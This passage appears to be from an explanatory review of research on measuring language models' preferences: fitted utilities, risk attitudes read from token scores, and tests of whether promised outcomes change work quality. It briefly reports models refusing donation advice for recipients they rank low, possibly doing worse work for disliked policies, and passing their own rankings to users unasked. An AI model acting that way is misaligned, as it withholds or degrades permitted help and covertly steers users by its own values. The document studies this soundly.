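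Real choices are never perfectly consistent, so the researchers gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities instead of a single number. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance and Φ converts the result into a probability. For example, if the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues note that preferences alone determine utility only up to changes that keep the order. The sizes of the gaps come from the extra assumption that the noise follows a bell curve.

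Several kinds of consistency grew with the size or general ability of the models:

- Larger models chose more decisively and gave the same answer more often when the wording changed.
- Cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer, and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models.
- The fitted utilities predicted choices outside the fitting data more accurately.
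- The utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself.
- Models valued intermediate situations more nearly according to where they were likely to lead.

The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues call the rankings an emergent value system because nobody programmed them, separately sampled answers were still consistent with each other, and models seemed to use the rankings when answering open questions. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

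The consistency is a real discovery about these models, because random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples (2 of the 8 possible patterns for three pairs). But any stable criterion produces a consistent ranking, even one that isn't a value. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to put names in alphabetical order, and the models did so almost perfectly. Defining "values" as whatever a choice test measures would repeat the operationalists' mistake. The answers about paintings are better evidence because the format was different, although the questions were still about what to choose.

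### Utilities read from a single token

Researchers can skip the fitting step when a model's weights are public. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with probabilities that softmax computes from the tokens' scores. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove that softmax is equivalent to a standard model from economics. If we add random noise of a certain kind to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total, we pick each token with exactly its softmax probability, so the scores can serve as utilities.

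This equivalence holds for every network that ends in softmax, including an untrained one. Within one prompt, the scores are numbers, so they can't form a cycle. Buchanan and Foster recognise that a stable preference requires more, so they test whether the scores are consistent across separate prompts. They asked 12 models to choose between investments described by their expected return and their standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies.

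Every model ranked an investment with a higher return and less risk above one that was worse on both counts, and few choices formed cycles. But most models treated two identical investments very differently depending on their position. For Qwen 3 (14B), the average score corresponds to odds of about 2,000 to 1 in favour of one label. Adding a third option that was clearly worse than the other two should not affect the odds between them, but it changed Gemma 4's odds by a factor of roughly 15. Buchanan and Foster averaged over positions before estimating preferences. They conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, so it is safer to treat these utilities as ordinal than to compare the gaps between them.

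They then summarised each model's attitude to risk with one number, β, in the formula

utility = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. All 12 models were averse to risk, with β ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. That range matters in practice. Offered a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, a model at the low end should take the riskier investment and one at the high end the safer.

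The method also did well when the researchers knew the right answer. They trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose as if β were 0.0045, and recovered 0.00456 from its choices on new pairs of investments. With a target of 0.0001, they recovered 0.000087. Both estimates are close, but the paper's claim that the 95% intervals contain the targets is wrong by its own standard errors. The new pairs also had the same format as the training pairs. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether such a preference persists when a model reasons at length or makes other kinds of decision.

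### Offering models what they prefer

A person who prefers one outcome to another will often work harder for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to the models' choices about saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals, and enacting policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and saving more members of a group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

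Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two pieces without seeing the promise. The researchers used the same procedure for several other differences between prompts:

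| Prompt tested | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Outcome the model ranks high | A children's hospital project | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Plain request for maximum effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
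| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference for any model on any task, while asking for effort helped in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Reports on failures were 66 words longer on average with the request for effort and less than 2 words longer with a preferred outcome. The win rates exclude ties, which made up more than half of the comparisons between high and low outcomes. Even at the top of its interval, the effect of a preferred outcome would be less than a seventh of the effect of asking for effort.

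Zhou and Ackerman also ruled out some simple explanations. Asking the models for effort improved their work, so they were not already performing as well as they could. Larger gaps in utility did not reliably produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference.

### Did the models believe the offer?

A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, suggested that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. This is the trade-off between beliefs and values again. A model that gives the promise a 1% chance of being kept and values the outcome at 100 has the same expected gain as one that gives it a 50% chance and values the outcome at 2. We therefore can't tell from poor motivation alone whether a model doesn't value the outcome or doesn't believe the promise.

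The reply in the discussion was that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the work, and that in their written reasoning the models rarely showed suspicion and much more often took the offer at face value. The second argument is better, because a model trained to avoid helping with biological weapons might write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes a sponsor exists. The harmful prompts therefore show that the models took in the text about outcomes, but not that they believed it.

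The null result is less clear in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps in utility, where the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. According to the post, this came entirely from the policies, apparently because models did worse work for low-ranked policies rather than better work for high-ranked ones. The lowest-ranked policies included a total ban on abortion and the mass deportation of immigrants. A low ranking may therefore sometimes affect a model's work, but training against harmful requests could explain both the low ranking and the poor work.

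### Real preferences, or answers to one kind of question?

If the models did believe the offer, their preferences might be real but not affect how well they write. Companies train models to be helpful whatever the task is for, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this training may outweigh a weak preference. A request for effort works with that training because it is an instruction, while a promise to save pandas doesn't tell the model to do anything. Zhou and Ackerman go further and conclude that choice tests do not find "desires" that motivate behaviour as preferences do in animals, which fits their results on writing quality.

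The ranking may also be an effect of the choice format. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences fitted to standard questionnaires with those fitted to moves in strategic games. Models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment in the questionnaires than in the games. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in work for the Federal Reserve, found that most models preferred equal splits when dividing money, but that hiding the social context changed their choices. They estimated a stronger dislike of inequality than people show in similar experiments, while *Jointly Modeling Preferences* puts it close to zero in both questionnaires and games. The studies used different tasks, which may explain the conflict, but it is still a reason not to treat either estimate as a fixed property of language models.

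Slama and colleagues provide the best evidence that models' preferences extend beyond the choice test. They measured five models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, they then asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The ranking implied by this advice correlated with the preference ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. A user who asks for advice may therefore receive the model's own ranking without knowing it. The study is only a modest test of transfer, though, because "Which should I donate to?" closely resembles "Which do you prefer?".

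Refusals are a more independent test, because nobody asks a model to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often to give donation advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The researchers caution that these are correlations. A controversial recipient might rank low and also prompt refusals without either causing the other. When the models answered reading questions to win money for a recipient, two never refused, one refused more often for recipients it ranked low, one did the opposite, and one showed no clear pattern.

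The accuracy of those answers depended little on who would benefit. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no difference. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small one. Judges comparing two essays would find a difference of under one percentage point very hard to see.
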